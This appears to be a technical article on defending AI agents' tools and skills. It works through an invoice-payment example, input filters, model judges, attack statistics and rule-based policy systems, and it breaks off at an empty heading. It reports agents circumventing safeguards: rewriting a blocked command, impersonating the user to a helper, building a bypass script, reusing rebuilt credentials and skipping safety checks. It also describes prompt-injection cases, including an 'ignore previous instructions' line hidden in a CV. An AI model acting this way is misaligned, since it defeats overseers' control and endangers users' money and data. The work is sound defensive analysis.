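# Runtime Protection and Formal Verification for AI Agent Tools and Skills

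## How agents use tools and skills, and where a security check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is complete. Agents act through tools, which are ordinary programs that the model can call by name. They gain new abilities from skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users often download from strangers. An agent may have access to a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account, so a mistake or an attack can do real damage. Runtime protection means checks that run while the agent works. Formal verification happens before a skill runs and uses mathematical proof to establish the limits of what the skill can do.

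### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model on its own only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. To let it take actions, developers add a list of tools to the text the model receives, alongside the user's request. Each entry gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments the tool accepts. If the model then writes a tool call, such as a request for `read_file` with the argument `march/invoice-114.pdf`, the surrounding software runs the matching program and adds the output to the text. The model then continues with the invoice's contents as part of its input.

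Ordinary code, not the model itself, opens files and network connections, and that code can log, alter or block the model's requests.

Many tools run on servers that belong to someone else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to them. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers by December 2025 in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Microsoft, which is developing security software for these connections, describes the usual sequence. The agent's software connects to a server and receives its tool definitions. The model picks a tool from the descriptions and fills in the arguments, the software sends the request, and the server executes it. MCP has no built-in step that checks whether a given agent may make a given call.

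The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution and to get the user's consent before invoking any of them, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that an MCP server declares the form of its inputs and outputs but not the access it needs, so a tool advertised as a file search could also run any command on the machine.

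### What a skill contains

A skill tells an agent how to do a particular kind of job. The format's official definition, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with a manifest, a short block of labelled fields. Two fields are required, a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow as free-form text. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run, commonly in Python, Bash or JavaScript, along with reference documents and templates.

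No field in the standard manifest limits what a skill can access. Authors can use the free-text `compatibility` field to mention that a skill needs the internet. The experimental `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. A manifest needs something beyond the standard to restrict a skill to declared capabilities, which are permissions for particular kinds of access, such as reading files.

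Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded under the Linux Foundation in 2025. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Developers had published 1 million skills and users had installed nearly 280 million copies, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still on a proposed roadmap.

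### From the marketplace to the running script

Users find many of these skills in marketplaces, which are public registries. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs one called skills.sh, where users browse by category and popularity and install a skill with a single command. Newcomers have little besides popularity to judge a skill by. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, has its own marketplace. Bhardwaj reports that, as of February 2026, an author could publish there without a review, a signature or any declaration of capabilities.

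Some skills reach an agent without going through a marketplace. A programmer who downloads a code repository may get a skills folder with it, and an agent working in the repository can pick the folder up automatically. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* suggests that developers load such skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, but does not require it. MCP servers can now supply skills too. Claude, Anthropic's model, gained support for this in a public beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) presents this as a convenience, because the skills update with the server and the user has nothing to install. But without an installation step, users and scanners lose the point at which they would normally inspect the folder.

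Skills load in stages to save space in the model's context window. At the start of a session, the agent's software gives the model only the name and description of each skill, roughly 100 tokens each. When a task seems to match a description, the software loads the full SKILL.md, and the agent opens scripts and reference files only when the instructions call for them. In most implementations, the model's judgement triggers the loading. Once a third party's skill is loaded, its instructions are in the same context window as the user's request.

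A script that the agent starts is an ordinary process, and by default the operating system lets it access whatever the user's account can. OpenClaw skills run with the agent's full system privileges. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before many actions, but a skill can use its `allowed-tools` field to pre-approve the listed tools for the current turn. Despite its name, the field leaves every other tool available. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the product's documentation, warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way, even during an unattended run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted.

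The same documentation describes a way for skills to run shell commands without the model choosing to. A SKILL.md file can contain a shell command, which Claude Code runs and replaces with its output before the model reads the skill. Claude Code allows this in skills that the user has stored directly on their own machine, but disables it in skills that it copies there from the user's online account.

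### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that steers the agent away from what its user asked. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system itself passes the CV to the model.

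David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 to correct a comparison that many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the hidden sentence in the CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses every token in the same way, to predict what follows.

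Developers can mark untrusted passages with special tags, or train a model to prioritize its real instructions. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But the model itself has no built-in distinction between instructions and other text, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a hostile sentence until one version works. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should assume a model is "inherently confusable". This is an argument from how the models work, not a proof, and better training could still make successful attacks rare. Either way, the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

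Microsoft ran 45 hostile prompts and 15 legitimate ones against a model that had written instructions to follow safety rules but no other added safeguards. More than one in four of the hostile prompts succeeded. The test was small, and Microsoft published it to introduce a product that adds other safeguards, so the exact rate means little for other systems.

### One payment, from text to bank

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper uses an agent to pay suppliers and has installed an invoice skill. The skill's manifest, written in an extended format, declares that it can read files and write to the network. The skill is not malicious. It instructs the agent to extract the text of each PDF in a folder, find the payee and the amount, and submit the payment through the bank's online interface. One invoice in the folder has a line of tiny grey type at the bottom instructing whoever processes the document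 to pay a different payee, and it includes that payee's account number.

A script extracts everything in the PDF, including the grey line, and the agent's software adds it to the model's input. The model processes the bookkeeper's request, the skill's instructions and the invoice as one sequence. If the injection works, the model outputs a tool call to pay the new account, containing a payment tool's name and, as arguments, a payee, an account number and an amount. The agent's software then starts the program behind the tool. Like every program, it must go through the operating system to get a network connection, which it uses to send the payment request. The bank then moves the money on computers that the firm does not control, and the firm may not get it back.

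A check can sit at four points along this path.

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | How far things have gone |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | The skill's manifest, instructions and scripts | Nothing has run |
| On input | Text on its way to the model: documents, web pages, tool descriptions, tool results | The model has not read the text |
| On the proposed call | The tool's name and arguments, and any record of earlier steps | The model has decided, but nothing has executed |
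| On the observed effect | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The action is under way or over |

Several kinds of check can sit at the same point. An input filter is meant to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. Either a model judge or a deterministic check can review the proposed call. A model judge is a second model that assesses whether the action looks acceptable, and its verdict may change when someone rewords the request. A deterministic check runs in ordinary code and always gives the same verdict on the same call in the same state, such as a rule that refuses any payment above £5,000.

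Some checks examine the observed effects of a tool call because the call itself can show very little about what it will do. A call that runs `process.py` is one short command, but the script may open hundreds of files. To limit such a script, engineers often run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network addresses and programs a process can reach.

Even if the firm had a check at every one of these points, the fraudulent payment might get through. A scanner that read the invoice skill's folder at installation might find nothing to object to. An input filter might not distinguish the planted line from the payees, account numbers and due dates that fill every invoice. The payment call contains a valid account number and a plausible amount, so a rule or a model judge might not detect that the payee is wrong. Monitoring files and connections might not help either,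 because the fraudulent payment may open only those that an honest payment would. Even a proof that the skill never exceeds its two declared capabilities might not rule out this payment.

### Three sources of harm

In the invoice case, a legitimate skill receives malicious content. The attacker only had to get a document into a folder, and neither the skill's author nor the bookkeeper did anything wrong.

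An attacker who publishes a hostile skill doesn't need a poisoned document, because the attacker writes the skill's instructions and scripts and waits for people to install it. The model only has to run the scripts, which can then steal passwords. In early 2026, the ClawHavoc campaign put hundreds of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace.

An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. Suppose the bank rejects a legitimate payment because it exceeds a daily limit. To finish the job, the agent might split the payment into two smaller ones or use an administrator's password it found in a nearby file. The bookkeeper never authorised either action, but a filter would find no hostile text because the skill is sound and the invoice is genuine.

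Any check that stops such actions will sometimes stop harmless ones too. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags or blocks. At a rate of 1 per cent, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about ten wrongly flagged or blocked, and a bookkeeper who has to overrule ten alarms a day may soon approve the calls without reading them. A defence therefore needs testing on ordinary work as well as on attacks. Researchers use the AgentDojo benchmark for this. It gives agents tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, runs them with and without prompt injections, and records how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds.

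## The case for detecting hostile input and judging actions with a model

Many companies that sell AI agents protect them with more machine learning. Classifiers check the text an agent is about to read, extra training makes the agent's own model harder to mislead, and another model reviews the agent's proposed actions. The case for this approach is that harm depends on meaning and context. Uploading code to the user's team repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public repository leaks it. A payment to an unfamiliar account may be theft or the first payment to a new supplier. A check has to consider what the user asked for to tell these cases apart, and a language model can do that.

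Rules written in advance cover only the tasks their writers thought of. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A model judge can assess kinds of action that nobody listed. Anthropic also expects its judge to become safer as models' judgement improves, without the agent having to stop for permission.

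Some critics of model judges accept part of this argument. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that enforces fixed rules. They built it because model judges are themselves open to prompt injection and cannot give a formal guarantee. But they exclude what they call purely semantic attacks, which break no rule about where data may flow. In their view, no formal guardrail can prevent these attacks without making the agent less useful. The fraudulent invoice payment nearly fits this description.

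### Filters on incoming text

An input filter is a classifier that scores each piece of text by how closely it resembles an attempt to redirect the agent. The filter flags text that scores above a threshold developers choose. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Harmless text is hard to classify because ordinary documents often contain instructions. An invoice contains a request to pay within 30 days, and a software project's notes list commands to run. The filter has to distinguish such instructions from those aimed at the agent.

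In Claude Code, a filter scans files, web pages, command output and replies from external tools before they enter the agent's context. When it flags something, the software passes the text on with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the filter protects the user only if the agent heeds the warning.

Anthropic calls these filters probes. In September 2026, it published test results with and without them in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's testing, published at release.) In one set of coding tests, the probes cut the share of injection attempts that succeeded against another Anthropic model, Opus 5, from 2.68 to 0.39 per cent. In tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen, injections against Fable 5.1 succeeded in only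 2 of 2,800 attempts without probes, which left almost nothing to improve, and the rate was the same with them.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the agent's model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes hostile text, the model reads it while working on a task, and the training reinforces responses that finish the user's task without obeying the hostile text. The training must reward finishing the task as well as resisting the attack, because a model that ignored every instruction it found in a file could not follow a skill.

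OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this method, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, for the model's improved resistance to injections. In the company's internal tests, the model resisted 99.79 per cent of injections, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The rate of successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of about eighteen, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. However, the tests also use GPT-Red, so they partly measure resistance to the kind of attacker that the model trained against.

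Results from an outside company are more informative. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems by attacking them, has a benchmark of 1,810 selected injections for coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI estimates that, with safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the attacker would still succeed in about one scenario in twelve.

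### A model judge at work

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands, and users approved nearly all of these requests. In auto mode, a model judge makes most of those decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Ordinary code sorts the tool calls first. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps a record of the changes. Narrow permissions that the user granted earlier still apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the judge. Shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project go to the judge.

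The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the judge into approving something, and removes the results because injections arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the judge can block the call without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. In Anthropic's tests of other designs, adding the explanations and results made the judge worse at catching an agent that exceeded its instructions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the least, but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

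The judge works in two stages:

1. It gives a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If the answer is to allow, the call runs.
2. If the answer is to block, the judge assesses the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Its written instructions contain more than twenty default rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, searching for usable passwords or switching off logs. Users can add rules and name the repositories and services they trust. When an action is blocked, the agent learns why and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

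Anthropic measured both kinds of error before the general release:

| Test cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

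The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses on the synthetic data. An agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about four wrongly blocked instead of 85, and each block would usually require one retry. The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain than the other figures because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

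In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewriting the judge's instructions but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

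An outside stress test in spring 2026, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced far worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how much a request could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (81.0 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8 per cent). Some of the missed actions were of kinds that auto mode never sends to the judge, but it still missed 70.3 per cent of the out-of-authority actions that it does send. This is a second-hand account of a small test, in which another Claude model labelled the actions and people checked the labels. Even so, the gap between 17 and 70 per cent suggests that a judge's miss rate depends heavily on how ambiguous the user's request is.

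Anthropic has since given the judge more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes help against deliberate attacks, but weaker evidence that they help with honest requests with unclear limits, which caused most of the trouble in Anthropic's own examples.

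Cases from Anthropic's internal use show why supporters want a judge that can interpret actions. A faulty security check was blocking Fable 5.1's version-control commands, so the model rewrote one so the check would not recognise it, and auto mode blocked the rewritten command. In another case, a helper agent refused to publish a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new helper with a message written as if it came from the user, and auto mode blocked that too. But when the judge was out of service, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to run any command placed in a text file, so that it could work through future outages, and saved the method as a skill. Anthropic found such workarounds in less than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it monitored.

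OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar judge called Auto-review. OpenAI tested what agents do after Auto-review refuses a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Each retry gives the judge another chance to approve a command it should block.

### How a small failure rate grows

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

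1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 per cent and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10 per cent, and the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach 63 per cent. Reducing *p* tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may be a serious obstacle for someone who has to compromise a new website for each attempt, but almost none for someone who can email a thousand invoices.

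Real attempts are rarely independent. If one firm in 100 always falls for an attack and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen firm still have only a 1 per cent chance of ever succeeding. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance than independent attempts would give, because later attempts improve on earlier ones. Wording that works on one copy of an agent will also often work on other copies that run the same model.

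The simple formula, which treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, can overestimate an attacker's chance of success over many attempts. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with probes on, and 2.05 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The formula predicts at least one success in about 39 of the scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18. Figures that VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, show the same pattern. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Repeated attempts still succeeded in many scenarios where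 a single attempt would probably have failed, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles attackers who have not studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the defences did far worse than in their original tests. Input filters are especially vulnerable to such attackers, because anyone who can query a filter, or a copy of it, can keep revising a text until it passes.

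Developers now run some tests of this kind themselves. For Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on the same 40 scenarios it would later attack. Against Opus 5 without probes, 2.68 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts against the same model. Probes reduced this to 18.21 per cent, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in every scenario. With probes on, the weaker attacker had succeeded in only 11 of the 40.

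The table gives results from the two September 2026 system cards. The first two rows show the estimated chance of at least one success in a scenario, and the others show the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No injection safeguards | 1.0% |
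| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, older Shade | 200 | Probes | 2.05%; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Probes | 12.80%; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.07%; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser use | 10 | Probes and judge | 0%; 0 of 110 scenarios |

Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test far easier for attackers than real-world conditions, because outside attackers usually do not know the exact deployment they are targeting and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is a fair objection to treating 12.80 per cent as a forecast, but it is weaker for a widely sold agent, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private.

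The zero in the last row should be read with similar caution. The attacks in that test came from work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to the judge. The same is true of a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But those Claude models failed only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without added safeguards, which left little room to measure what the judge contributed. And because the 720 attempts covered just 72 scenarios, a result of zero is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent of scenarios.

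### Detection as one layer

Supporters reply that no single check has to stop everything. To succeed, an injection has to get past the filter, mislead the agent's model, and produce a tool call that the judge classifies as safe and in line with the user's wishes. Suppose the filter and the model's training together stop 99 in 100 injections, and the judge stops 80 per cent of the harmful calls that result from the rest. Two injections in 1,000 then succeed, and a sandbox or a spending limit has to handle only those two.

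The multiplication works only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Hiding tool results from the judge helps because the text that misled the agent never reaches the judge. But layers can interfere with each other. When a separate filter flags a possible cyberattack request, Fable 5.1's software sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, since the filter may send it the most attack-like requests. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

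Detection also does not limit the loss from an injection that succeeds, which can still empty an account. A lower rate of mistakes may be all a user needs when those mistakes are small and reversible, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The invoice example

In the bookkeeper's case, a judge is probably most useful when the agent oversteps with no attacker involved. If the agent tries to use an administrator's password after the bank rejects a payment, the judge receives both the bookkeeper's request and that attempt, and auto mode's default rules cover agents that go looking for credentials. Even recent models overstep. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured an unauthorised transaction rate of 6.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 4.3 per cent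 when the model had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The same policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent.

A judge of this design has more difficulty with a hostile skill, because a script that came with the skill is already on the disk and the judge may receive little more than the command that starts it. When the agent writes the script itself, the contents appear in the tool calls and the judge can assess them. Scanners that read the skill before installation can examine the script itself.

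The filter might flag the planted line in the invoice, though less reliably if the wording resembles ordinary payment details. If the filter misses it, the agent's model might still ignore the line because of its training. If the model follows it, the judge receives a request to pay the month's invoices and a proposed payment to a named account, but not the invoice itself. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in its own design, where the judge cannot distinguish an item the agent looked up from one it made up if the user has not named it. A judge that blocked every payee the bookkeeper had not named would stop nearly all the legitimate payments, and one that allowed them would let this payment through. The firm could give the judge a list of approved suppliers and their account numbers, but a few lines of ordinary code could then make the same comparison.

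## The case for fixed permissions outside the model

Supporters of fixed permissions assume that the model will eventually make a harmful request, because of an attack or by mistake. They therefore let ordinary code, rather than the model, make the final decision about each action by checking it against rules written in advance. Text planted by an attacker may convince the model that a payment is urgent, but the code will still compare the recipient's account number with the permitted one. Fixed permissions limit the damage each harmful request can do, whereas better detection would make such requests rarer.

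In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) argue for fixed permissions outside the model, based on a year of running the Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can act to fix them. Mehta and Agarwal conclude that "the environment is the policy", meaning that the agent will sooner or later take any action the environment permits.

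### Four failures without an attacker

Four incidents led Microsoft to redesign the agent:

- During an early test, the agent's temporary login for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials to disk for reuse.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It uploaded the image, which was test data, to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
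- The agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It copied the credential into its report and stored it in its own memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case where a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

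An input filter would have had no hostile text to find in any of these cases. The agent's prompt had told it not to send data out, but that did not help either. Mehta and Agarwal's account shows that an agent can defeat a control it can read and rewrite. They do not report how often such failures happened, so their account cannot show that a good model judge would have missed them.

### The reference monitor

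Security engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any user might run a malicious program, so the protection could not depend on the programs behaving well. The proposed solution was a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

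1. Every action passes through it.
2. Nobody it controls can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Microsoft's original design failed the tampering requirement. The software that controlled the agent ran on the same machine as the code the model wrote, so the model's code could have modified or shut down any check there. The new design keeps the control software in a trusted environment and runs the model's code in a separate virtual machine. Making every action pass through the checks proved harder. Even after the redesign, Microsoft found that the agent could take a blocked action by a route that avoided the check. Microsoft has since closed that gap.

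The size requirement is the main reason for keeping language models out of the final decision. Nobody can test a large model on every input, but a programmer can read a short rule-matching procedure in an afternoon. The trusted base, meaning all the software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, includes that procedure, the code that intercepts the calls, and whatever stops the agent from editing the rules.

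### From a tool call to a verdict

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) checks tool calls before they run by modifying the software library through which the agent communicates with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It then applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

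Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries that contained an ordinary "or" condition. Aegis typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks came from known categories that its patterns also cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would block new kinds of attack. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the modified library, such as those from a script that contacts a server directly.

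A policy can instead list what is acceptable and refuse everything else. The bookkeeper's firm from the invoice example could use this one, in a notation adapted from a system called Progent:

```
approved_suppliers =
    ("Hartley Paper",   "40112233"),
    ("Orme Electrical", "55667788")

allow read_file
    when path matches "^march/[^/]+\.pdf$"

forbid submit_payment
    when amount > 5000
    fallback: ask the bookkeeper

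allow submit_payment
    when (payee, account) in approved_suppliers
```

Suppose the grey line in the invoice works, and the model proposes a payment of £1,840 to "Marsh Consulting", account 90817263. The check proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's software intercepts the call before the payment program starts.
2. The checker selects the two rules for `submit_payment` and ignores the rule for `read_file`.
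3. It tries the `forbid` rule first. The amount is below £5,000, so the rule does not apply.
4. It tries the `allow` rule. The payee and account are not on the list, so this rule does not apply either.
5. No rule has allowed the call, so the checker blocks it. It returns an error message, and the agent can continue with the other invoices.

A payment of £640 to Hartley Paper's listed account would go through, and one of £7,200 would wait for the bookkeeper. The rule checks the name and account number together because the attacker could otherwise combine an approved supplier's name with their own account number.

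This policy stops the theft no matter how persuasive the planted line is, provided the agent cannot edit the supplier list. It does not stop the agent from paying Hartley Paper twice or paying £4,900 for a £490 order. Someone also has to add each new supplier, and a fraudster could send that person a convincing invoice instead.

### What a rule can express

The bookkeeper's policy is short because the task is the same every month. A general assistant gets a different request each time, and few users would write a new policy for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model then revises the policy as the agent learns more.

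These revisions create a new opening for attackers, because the model that makes them reads tool results, which may contain an injection asking for wider permissions. Progent therefore checks each revision with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A revised policy *P*′ only narrows the permissions if

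*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. The solver searches for a counterexample, a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. It works from the conditions in the rules, so it covers every possible argument without trying them one by one. If there is no counterexample, the revision takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval.

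Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages, which is an expansion. Once the agent finds the right Slack recipient, the model restricts posting to that person, which is a narrowing. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a tool for sending email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

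On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent while the agent's success at ordinary tasks held up. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. However, the system approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore don't depend on the solver's guarantee and mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. A fixed policy based only on the user's request already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

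*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the policies. The solver check prevents this loosening if the approver refuses bad expansions, but it cannot detect a policy that was too permissive from the start. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because booking that hotel breaks no rule.

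*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives rule writers more freedom than Progent does. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A change in the agent's surroundings, such as rain in front of a self-driving car, can also trigger a rule. The conditions are ordinary Python functions that can examine the user's request and everything the agent has done so far, while Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call.

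No solver can reliably compare two arbitrary Python functions, so this freedom leaves AgentSpec without an equivalent of Progent's check for expansions. AgentSpec also misses dangers that nobody foresaw, because it lets an action proceed unless a rule forbids it. Progent instead blocks any action that no rule allows, which can stop harmless work that the rules didn't anticipate.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 prompts that asked a coding agent to do something risky. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 did not contain the flaw the prompt had asked for, so the rules missed 31. Most of those 31 leaked information through side effects such as timing. Human reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. In tests with household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the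 share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

These results are close to the best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the coding agent's rules instead, those rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs that the model had not seen. Some of its rules protected only the sensitive files named in its examples. One of its rules for robots banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

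### Reducing the history to a few facts

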